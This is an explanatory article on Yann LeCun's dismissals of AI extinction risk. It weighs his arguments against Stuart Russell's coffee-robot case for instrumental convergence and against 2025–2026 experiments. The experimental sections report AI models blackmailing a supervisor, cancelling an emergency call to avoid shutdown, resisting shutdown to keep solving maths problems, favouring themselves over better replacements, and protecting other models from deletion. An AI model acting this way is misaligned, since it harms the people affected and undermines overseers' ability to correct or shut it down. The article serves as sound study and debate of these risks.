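# Yann LeCun's broadcast rebuttals of AI extinction warnings

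## Who Yann LeCun is and which warnings he has answered

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist, born near Paris in 1960, who helped develop the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). He is one of the most prominent scientists to reject the warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He first became known for the convolutional network, a type of neural network. A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, which training changes example by example until the program's outputs are right. A convolutional network runs the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image, so it can recognise a handwritten 7 anywhere on a cheque. LeCun led this work at Bell Labs from 1988, and banks later used his group's system to read cheques.

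Before Bell Labs, he spent a year in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Journalists have called them the "godfathers of AI" ever since.

LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and still holds a chair there. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in December 2013 to lead its AI research, and he stayed for about twelve years. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) profiled him in November 2025, when he was preparing to leave and start a company. He is now executive chair of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Oreskovic (2026) described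 the sum as a bet against large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

LeCun has argued from two commercial positions. Until 2025 he was a senior employee of a company that gave away many of its models. Since then, investors have funded his attempt to show that most of the industry chose the wrong technology. These interests don't prove him right or wrong, and his view of extinction stayed the same when he changed jobs.

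### Language models, agents and extinction risk

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. Companies usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents are built around an LLM. An agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, without a person approving each step. It can therefore act on a mistake before anyone notices, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would.

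Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. The usual illustration is a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible ruins the world in the process. LeCun called the idea "just insane", according to the MIT Technology Review article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023).

Extinction risk, or existential risk, is the possibility that AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control of their future, even if everybody survives. Most scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have no agreed threshold for either, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* points out.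 Some of the quarrel between LeCun and his opponents comes from this lack of agreement.

### The warnings

In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but added, "I think they soon may be" (West, 2023, *AI won’t destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist*). When CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." Mogg reports in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* that Bengio thought the systems of the day were nowhere near an existential threat, but saw too much uncertainty about where the technology would be a few years later.

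On 30 May 2023 both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety hosts on its website. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, but more than a hundred professors of AI did, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

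The one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, probability or date, so people with quite different fears could easily sign it, and it is hard to rebut directly. LeCun has mostly rebutted particular scenarios instead, including some that a given signatory may never have believed.

Some business leaders shared the worry. Two weeks after the statement, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit. In the survey, 34% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years, another 8% said within five, and the remaining 58% were not worried.

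By late 2026 the warnings had become more urgent. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and he recently warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Bengio now wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, as he explained in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at LeCun's former employer, Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it.

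Wang was reacting to a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found the proof with the help of Claude, the company's language model. Common Dreams called the proof unverified, but Clubic's *La superintelligence arrive* reported soon afterwards that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, had validated it.

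### Where "preposterously ridiculous" comes from

LeCun gave his best-known reply on 13 June 2023, when Meta showed its AI research to invited journalists in Paris. Later accounts disagree about which news outlet he was talking to. A July 2023 news report, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), says he told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover is "preposterously ridiculous", while NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* credits the BBC.

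The BBC has the better claim to the remark, though not an exclusive one. Taylor places it at the press event, where a BBC reporter put a question to LeCun. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* was also there, and in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) he quotes LeCun calling the same fear "just preposterous". MIT Technology Review printed the phrase within the week, most likely from the same occasion. The BBC's account, which 21st Century Chronicle reposted, gives the most context. It was a written report of a press event, so LeCun's most famous "broadcast" rebuttal was not a broadcast.

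LeCun called it preposterously ridiculous to fear that scientists would one day switch on a superintelligent system "that is going to take over the world within minutes". But the BBC's opening lines applied the phrase to experts' fears of AI in general, and most later reports did the same. The difference matters because someone can find an overnight takeover absurd and still worry that people will lose control of AI over twenty years.

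LeCun also rejects the wider claim. TechSpot reported that when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." Two years later he told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

### His main appearances

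LeCun's verdict on extinction warnings has stayed the same since 2023, but his emphasis varies with the audience and the week's news. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that films such as *The Terminator* had conditioned people to fear intelligent machines. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes these remarks from a news report. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he complained that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. This is an objection to the warnings' effect, and it would apply equally if they were correct.

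LeCun's appearances in autumn 2026 responded to events. In the *Fortune* interview, he blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes (the isolated computing environments meant to contain them), according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. In Seoul on 12 October, he answered Amodei and Altman, who had raised the need to slow AI development. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports him saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. In November, he discussed jobs in an interview with the French magazine *Le Point*, covered in Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*, and then responded to Elon Musk, who had greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence.

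He has also debated his opponents on stage, most visibly at the Munk Debate in Toronto. *Munk AI debate*, a critical commentary on that evening, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within fifty years, and treats the size of that probability as the question that matters.

| Date | Outlet or occasion | Format | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | BBC, at Meta's Paris event | Press event, printed | A takeover "within minutes" is "preposterously ridiculous" | 21st Century Chronicle |
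| June 2023 | Munk Debate, Toronto | Live debate, streamed | AI is not an existential threat | *Munk AI debate* |
| October 2023 | *Financial Times* | Printed interview | Intelligent machines would have no reason to compete with people | Belshaw |
| October 2024 | *Wall Street Journal* | Printed interview | The threat to humanity is "complete B.S." | TechSpot |
| May 2026 | Axios | Printed interview | Extinction fears are "extremely destructive" and wrong | Axios |
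| 1 October 2026 | *Fortune* | Printed interview | "Zero concerns" about human extinction | Forlini |
| 12 October 2026 | Panel and press conference, Seoul | Live event, printed | AI taking over the world is science fiction | 박 |
| November 2026 | *Le Point* | Printed interview | AI smarter than people is still very far off | Clubic |
| 22 November 2026 | X | Written post | AI that cannot drive like a teenager is "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" | NDTV |

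Most of LeCun's short, quotable dismissals appeared in print. He has also made his case aloud, on the Lex Fridman podcast in early 2024, at Davos in January 2025 and at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

### What he concedes, and when he expects it

LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would surpass human intelligence. He told the journalists that people who imagine catastrophes have existing language models in mind, and he agreed that these models are unsafe: "They say it's not safe. They are right." But he said LLMs are not the future. He accepted some regulation and wanted separate rules for each use, so that an AI system in a car would face different requirements from one that reads medical scans.

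Even LeCun's firmer denials are sometimes qualified. "There's certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", he said in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Bengio said nearly the same about the systems of 2023, but the two disagree about future systems.

LeCun said in June 2023 that researchers still lacked essential concepts and that human-level AI would take years if not decades to arrive. He expected it to come gradually, with a machine perhaps as capable as a rat along the way. In *Le Point* in November 2026, he still placed AI smarter than people very far off. Neither statement gives a year, so both are hard to check. But he allowed for "years" in 2023, and the near end of his range has since moved back by about as much time as has passed.

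A second forecast from the Paris event is easier to check. Kahn reports that LeCun predicted developers would almost completely abandon LLMs for better algorithms within a few years. Nearly three and a half years later, they have not. LLMs drive the agents that he and his opponents argue about, and they still dominate the field enough that a company could raise a billion dollars to bet against them. The forecast may still come true late, but it has failed so far, which is a reason for caution about his other predictions on the subject.

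His description of the models has changed too. According to Kahn, LeCun thought in 2023 that LLMs were uncontrollable and suspected that no restraint on their behaviour would hold for long. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (adjust them with further training) so that they do not give dangerous answers. He also said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research is largely mathematics and software, and Wang fears a model good enough at both to improve itself.

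LeCun prefers to measure intelligence by competence in the physical world. He replied to Musk that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. One reader objected that the teenager had already had 17 years of training.

### Six separate arguments

In interviews these points tend to arrive together, as if they were one case. They are not, and they support different conclusions. If LLMs really are a dead end, extinction is less likely to be near. That cannot make the eventual machines safe, because LeCun agrees that they are coming and has founded a company to work on them. For lasting reassurance he has to rely on what he says about the motives of machines, about their design and about engineering practice. His accusation against the companies could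 be entirely accurate while the danger they describe was real. Put separately, the arguments are these:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and people who expect one are projecting human nature onto machines.
2. LLMs do not understand the physical world, because they lack a world model: an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, in particular as a result of one's own actions.
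3. LLMs cannot plan, that is, search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result meets a goal.
4. Engineers can build a different kind of system, which LeCun calls objective-driven AI, that pursues set objectives only within fixed guardrails.
5. AI will improve gradually, and engineers will make it safe as they did the turbojet, by testing it, keeping an off switch and declining to build whatever looks dangerous.
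6. Companies that support strict licensing of powerful AI want rules that would hold back open models and smaller competitors.

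## Whether an intelligent machine would want to dominate people

When the BBC asked LeCun in June 2023 whether AI would take over the world, he said no, and called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines", as Mogg reported. This is the argument he gives most often on air. It has four steps:

1. People want to dominate each other because evolution built that wish into them, as it did into other animals that live in hierarchies.
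2. AI systems did not evolve that way.
3. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and supplies no goals of its own.
4. So a machine could become far more intelligent than people without wanting to rule them, unless somebody built the wish in.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument more fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our history as often violent primates, when clever individuals rose in the group and left more offspring. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI never went through natural selection, so they conclude that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

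They did not claim that AI was harmless. In the same article they imagined armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, though on human orders.

LeCun's favourite example of an intelligent animal with no desire to dominate is the orangutan. Humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have that desire built in, he said in 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said orangutans lack it because they are not a social species, and he considers them almost as smart as humans. His article with Zador is more careful, noting that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. Male elephants frequently fight for dominance, while female elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

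Orangutans are enough to show that intelligence can exist without much appetite for power, and few of LeCun's opponents would deny it. But people have cleared large areas of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil, and hardly any of them wanted to dominate orangutans. On the podcast, LeCun described the fear that AI systems would eliminate people "simply because they don't care about us" and called it preposterous, arguing that machines will not be a competing species and will not desire to dominate. That is a poor answer, because machines could harm people through indifference without wanting to dominate them.

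His other example is the workplace. He told TIME that the people who want to be leaders are mostly not the most intelligent, and he wrote in a social media post covered by The Decoder that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He also says he has managed many people smarter than himself and enjoyed it. According to Entrepreneur, he predicted in a talk with Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, that people would be the bosses of superintelligent AI staff. He told Axios much the same in May 2026.

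The comparison with managers is weaker than the one with orangutans. A manager can direct smarter employees because they need their salaries, courts enforce their contracts, and no employee is capable enough to ignore everyone else. The dispute is over whether anything similar would restrain a superintelligent machine.

LeCun does have support on evolution from an essay by the psychologist Peter Marshall, which Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises. Marshall disagreed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has argued that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns as it develops. Marshall pointed out that natural selection makes useful traits more common over generations, but that does not mean an individual rabbit has an instruction to stay alive. Even if AI systems went through something comparable, we could not infer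 from it what continued operation means for any one of them.

Marshall also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It does this because its designers needed it to finish the floor, not because it has a survival instinct.

### Russell's coffee robot

An instrumental goal is a goal pursued because it helps to reach another, as when a robot vacuum cleaner recharges so that it can keep cleaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so machines built for different purposes might all come to pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

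Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, debated this question with LeCun in 2019, in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell described a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent collects rewards by choosing actions, each of which leads to a new situation with some probability. In his example, the agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

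Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*, while pressing the button has an expected value of 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee.
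- Someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
- Its makers would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms later.
- Any machine remains vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

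LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to give it moronic goals. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, so people build cars with brakes.

In the toy model, the safeguard works. Suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for switching off the human. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*, and a large enough *c* stops it altogether. But *c* penalizes only that one action. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, suggested that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The amended objective does not penalize the force field, so building it still raises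 the robot's expected value from 1 − *p* to 1. The designers would have to penalize every way of staying switched on, including those they had not thought of.

LeCun's answer to that is that people change an objective when it has bad effects, as they do with laws. He gave the example of his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company full of capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example helps both of them. Facebook did correct its objective, as LeCun says people will, but Russell is worried about machines that can resist correction, which a program that ranks posts cannot do.

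LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. Russell regards a fossil-fuel company as a machine for maximising profit, and he said these companies had planned for global warming decades ahead and outwitted everyone else. LeCun argued that societies have always had to manage such entities through laws and incentives, and that machines will be easier to manage because engineers can change their objectives directly.

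By the end they agreed on more than the tone suggested. LeCun accepted that objectives must be open to revision because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He never denied that the coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, though he considered instrumental goals "much weaker drives of behavior" than built-in ones and cited the orangutans again. But he disputed the risk of accidentally building a machine that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that nobody can change.

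So their disagreement is over the last clause of the fourth step, "unless somebody built the wish in". Russell says an ordinary goal accidentally builds in something close enough to that wish. LeCun replies that competent designers would prevent this, or notice and fix it. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineers and their employers, so the psychology of apes has no bearing on it. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that companies would wait until their systems were safe enough before selling them. LeCun still told Fridman in 2024 that a desire to dominate "has to be hardwired" into an intelligent system.

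LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance, he wrote, and it then carried out its task with no regard to the objective and no means of finding new strategies in the real world. That was a fair description at the time, but it fits today's agents much less well, since they try one approach after another until a task is done.

Russell's argument has gaps as well. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the thread saw that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training produces it. One toy example cannot settle that. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two missing premises. First, a real system might have many goals, including respect for what people want, and something that serves one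 goal may not serve the whole set. Second, deriving extinction from the argument requires showing that a machine would resist shutdown even when its own actions were leading to a catastrophe that would ruin many of the goals it might have. Thorstad does not claim that these premises are false, only that nobody has adequately supported them. Experiments can partly answer whether trained systems have reassuring goals, such as respect for what people want.

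### Experiments on self-preservation

Bengio tried to mediate between the two in 2019. He has since told *The Guardian* that the most advanced models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings", according to Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*.

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to the emails of a fictional company. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers published "Agentic Misalignment", which tested 16 major models in similar scenarios.

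News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* puts the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 at about 84% in one scenario. In a more extreme test, models could stop an executive from shutting them down by canceling an emergency call for him while he was trapped in a room with little oxygen. News Ghana says they did so about 60% of the time on average.

These numbers are alarming, but it is less clear what they measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence for self-preservation as only weakly positive. The scenarios offered two choices, and the harmful one was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the researchers may have mistaken problem-solving for a concern with survival. Some models justified their actions by citing their value to the company. Anthropic's researchers,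 however, thought the artificial setting might lead them to underestimate the behaviour. They did not test slower strategies, such as concealing abilities or gathering resources, which would be closer to what people mean by a takeover.

The problem-solving objection is a good one against anyone who thinks Claude is afraid to die, but it doesn't count against Russell's argument, in which the robot is only solving a problem.

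A simpler experiment gives more insight into causes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

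The researchers then asked the models to comply with shutdown, which cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The placement of the instruction also mattered. News Ghana reports that Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing orders and is supposed to carry more authority.

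Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to go on to the next task. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system with a strong desire to survive should have kept resisting after being told that.

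LeCun could fairly claim this as a success for his method. Researchers found bad behaviour, added terms, and the behaviour mostly went away. But it took them several attempts, and only some maths problems were at stake.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic of that year's experiments that measured rates across many models. It avoids the subject of survival because companies train their models to deny any wish for it. Each of 23 models had to decide whether to replace an AI system with a newer one that always scored higher on average on standard tests, by up to five percentage points. Each model made every decision twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favoured whichever system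 it was playing. A model that based its decisions only on the test scores would have a rate close to zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7%. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3%, so a new version can be much worse than the old one.

The rates did not follow general ability, which Migliarini and colleagues measured with hard science questions. That fits LeCun's remark to TIME that there is "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", at least for this far milder tendency. Earlier work points the other way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals,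 and that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. But they used questionnaires, and a model's answers may not predict what it does.

Migliarini and colleagues also added single sentences to the instructions for Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model comes in a standard version and a reasoning version that works through a problem at length before it answers.

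| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| You are honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| A competitor will answer as well | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
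| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

A general appeal to good character had no effect. A direct order to accept replacement helped a great deal, but the standard version still favoured itself in almost a third of cases.

The results in the right-hand column are hard to explain on Russell's account. His robot resists shutdown because it reasons about the consequences, so more reasoning should produce more resistance, but in these models it produced less. Perhaps their self-preference comes from something more like habit than calculation. Or the reasoning version may detect that it is being tested, since its rate fell further when the researchers told it that it was. Migliarini and colleagues cannot rule out that some models behave better because they recognise the test. The baseline for the reasoning version also varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences in that column may be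 noise.

A deeper problem is that a barrister who argues for whichever side hires her would score 100% on the measure, without any thought for her own survival. Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Overall, the outsiders' judgments tended to match the new system's, and in the models with the highest rates, the old system's judgments were the ones that differed. But when the improvement was small, the outsider in the one model they plot mostly wanted to keep the old system too. Small improvements made up about half of the scenarios and produced the most apparent self-preservation. So some of the score probably comes from models overselling the new system when they play that role.

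In another version, the old system was a known security risk, more likely to write malicious code. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the stakes don't affect the bias, but in their own results the rate fell by 11 to 18 points in three of the six models tested and rose in the other three.

The experiments refute the claim that a machine needs a built-in instinct before it will act to stay switched on. They fall well short of showing a stable wish to survive, let alone to dominate people, because a sentence or two of instruction often removes the behaviour. The tests were also staged, unlike the recent incidents with rogue agents that LeCun blames on leaky sandboxes.

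### Whether models inherit human drives from human text

If current AI mostly replays human knowledge, as LeCun said in Seoul, the second step of his argument is weaker than it looks. LLMs did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of people who did, including what those people wrote about war, ambition, jealousy and office politics, and about HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers that LeCun and Zador mention in their article. A program that predicts what a person would write next has to predict what a frightened or power-hungry person would write, so it could reproduce that person's behaviour without having the instinct behind it.

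Futurism plays down the experiments with a similar explanation, that the models pick up patterns from their training data and are bad at following instructions. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the behavior less harmful to the supervisor with the affair, who would receive the same email either way.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that such behaviour can come from text. The researchers trained models on short exchanges in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. They then tested the models in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The trained behaviour carried over to these longer conversations.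 In one that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on a narrow theme, the result shows that models can learn the behaviour from text, but not that they pick it up from ordinary web pages. Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reports a related study in which models chose to harm users to escape a pain-like state they had learned from human text.

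Some results look more like human loyalty than like Russell's calculation. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven advanced models simple tasks that would cause another model's deletion. All seven often protected the other model without being asked, and did so more often when they had a good relationship with it, according to tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*. The coffee argument does not predict this, because another model's survival doesn't help with the task. Migliarini and colleagues saw something similar when they used the names and test results of real products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor 89% of the time, but by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. In LeCun's comparison of animals, this favouritism is closer to the behaviour of chimpanzees than to that of orangutans. Migliarini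 and colleagues can't tell whether it comes from what the model has read about product families or from deliberate tuning.

The Berkeley and Santa Cruz result also bears on the last of LeCun's five answers to Russell. He still counts on good AI systems to police rogue ones, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. That plan would need work if AI systems tend to protect one another.

LeCun can reply that he isn't defending LLMs. He places his hopes in objective-driven AI, which would learn how the world works largely from video and would have less human writing to imitate. But such a system would choose its actions by optimising an explicit objective, as the coffee robot does. Russell's argument therefore applies most directly to the design that avoids inherited human drives, and that design's safety would depend on its guardrails.

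## Whether language models understand the physical world

LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that "AI sucks," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said today's systems handle language well enough to fool people into thinking they are smart, but are "completely helpless" in the physical world. If he is right, making chatbots bigger will not be enough to produce the machines Hinton and Bengio fear.

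LeCun says these systems lack a world model, and he has a definite thing in mind. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, distinguish two kinds. An unconditional world model takes the state of the world at one moment and predicts the next state. Astronomers have models like this for the planets, which they can watch but not push around. A conditional or causal world model also takes in an action that somebody might perform:

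next state = *f*(current state, action)

The state needs to include only what matters for the action. An LLM's main training instead teaches it how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. LeCun claims that a system can become extremely good at this without ever acquiring *f*, which describes how the world responds to what you do.

LeCun's reasons are partly about how people think. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees without words, and he regards language as a very approximate record of such mental pictures. Babies of around eight months repeatedly throw toys from their highchairs, and LeCun thinks they are experimenting with gravity by predicting what will happen, acting, and comparing the result with the prediction. An LLM learning from text does not handle objects, so it cannot run such experiments.

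In a 2022 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun allowed that a learner could acquire a causal model without acting itself, by watching other people act and seeing what happens. Text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next. So his case that language models don't understand the physical world also depends on the claim that these descriptions leave out too much.

### The cat, the teenager and the four-year-old

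LeCun has compared AI unfavourably with pets for years. Citi Newsroom reported that he told the Viva Tech conference in Paris that systems like ChatGPT weren't even as smart as dogs or cats, because they were "purely trained on text". In the 2022 podcast episode, he said that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons and that cats have a fantastic grasp of intuitive physics. He also thought they had causal models, since many cats can work out how to get what they want.

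A reader of Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* objected that a cat's neurons handle sight, hearing and movement as well as reasoning. Another answered that LeCun was talking about neural networks in general, including the ones that control robots, and that a capable robot cat was still some way off. The comparison is therefore mostly about robotics. It is good evidence that skill with symbols and skill with objects can exist separately. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, in which chess and integrals are easy for computers but grasping a cup is hard. The comparison doesn't show that either skill ranks above the other.

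LeCun's second comparison, which he later put to Musk, is with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. At the India AI Impact Summit, he contrasted this with AI's success in the bar exam and maths olympiads. "We're missing something big," he said, according to Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*.

LeCun accepts that a teenager learning to drive starts with years of background knowledge. In 2022 he said that babies learn how objects behave mostly by watching, and the learner driver draws on that. Someone driving beside a cliff knows in advance that turning the wheel towards it would send the car over the edge. A system that learns only by trial and error, without a model of the world, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

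That is a fair account of what the teenager has, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about language models in particular, because the companies that build self-driving cars have never relied on text. They have cameras, simulators and enormous amounts of recorded driving. If their cars still learn more slowly than a teenager, a shortage of sensory data is not the whole explanation.

LeCun's third comparison is supposed to show a shortage of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In slides for his more recent lectures, LeCun assumes that the optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. That makes 2 megabytes a second, or 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four. On the same slides, a large language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. So the child and the model have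 taken in about the same amount of data.

LeCun has used other figures. In an earlier version, which he gave on the podcast in 2024 and Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, he assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the biggest LLMs. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he puts the rate at about one megabyte a second. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, he said that all the text on the internet came to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old had seen about as much. The Next Web reported this under the headline *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, which overstates his comparison.

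| Where the version appears | Optic nerve, per second | Child's total by age four | Text | Child compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le; Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 megabytes | 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 50 times as much |
| Economist Writing Every Day | 1 megabyte | 10¹⁴ bytes (0.6 × 10¹⁴ before rounding) | 400,000 years of reading | Not stated |
| Recent lecture slides | 2 megabytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | About the same |
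| The Next Web | Not stated | About 10¹⁴ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | About the same |

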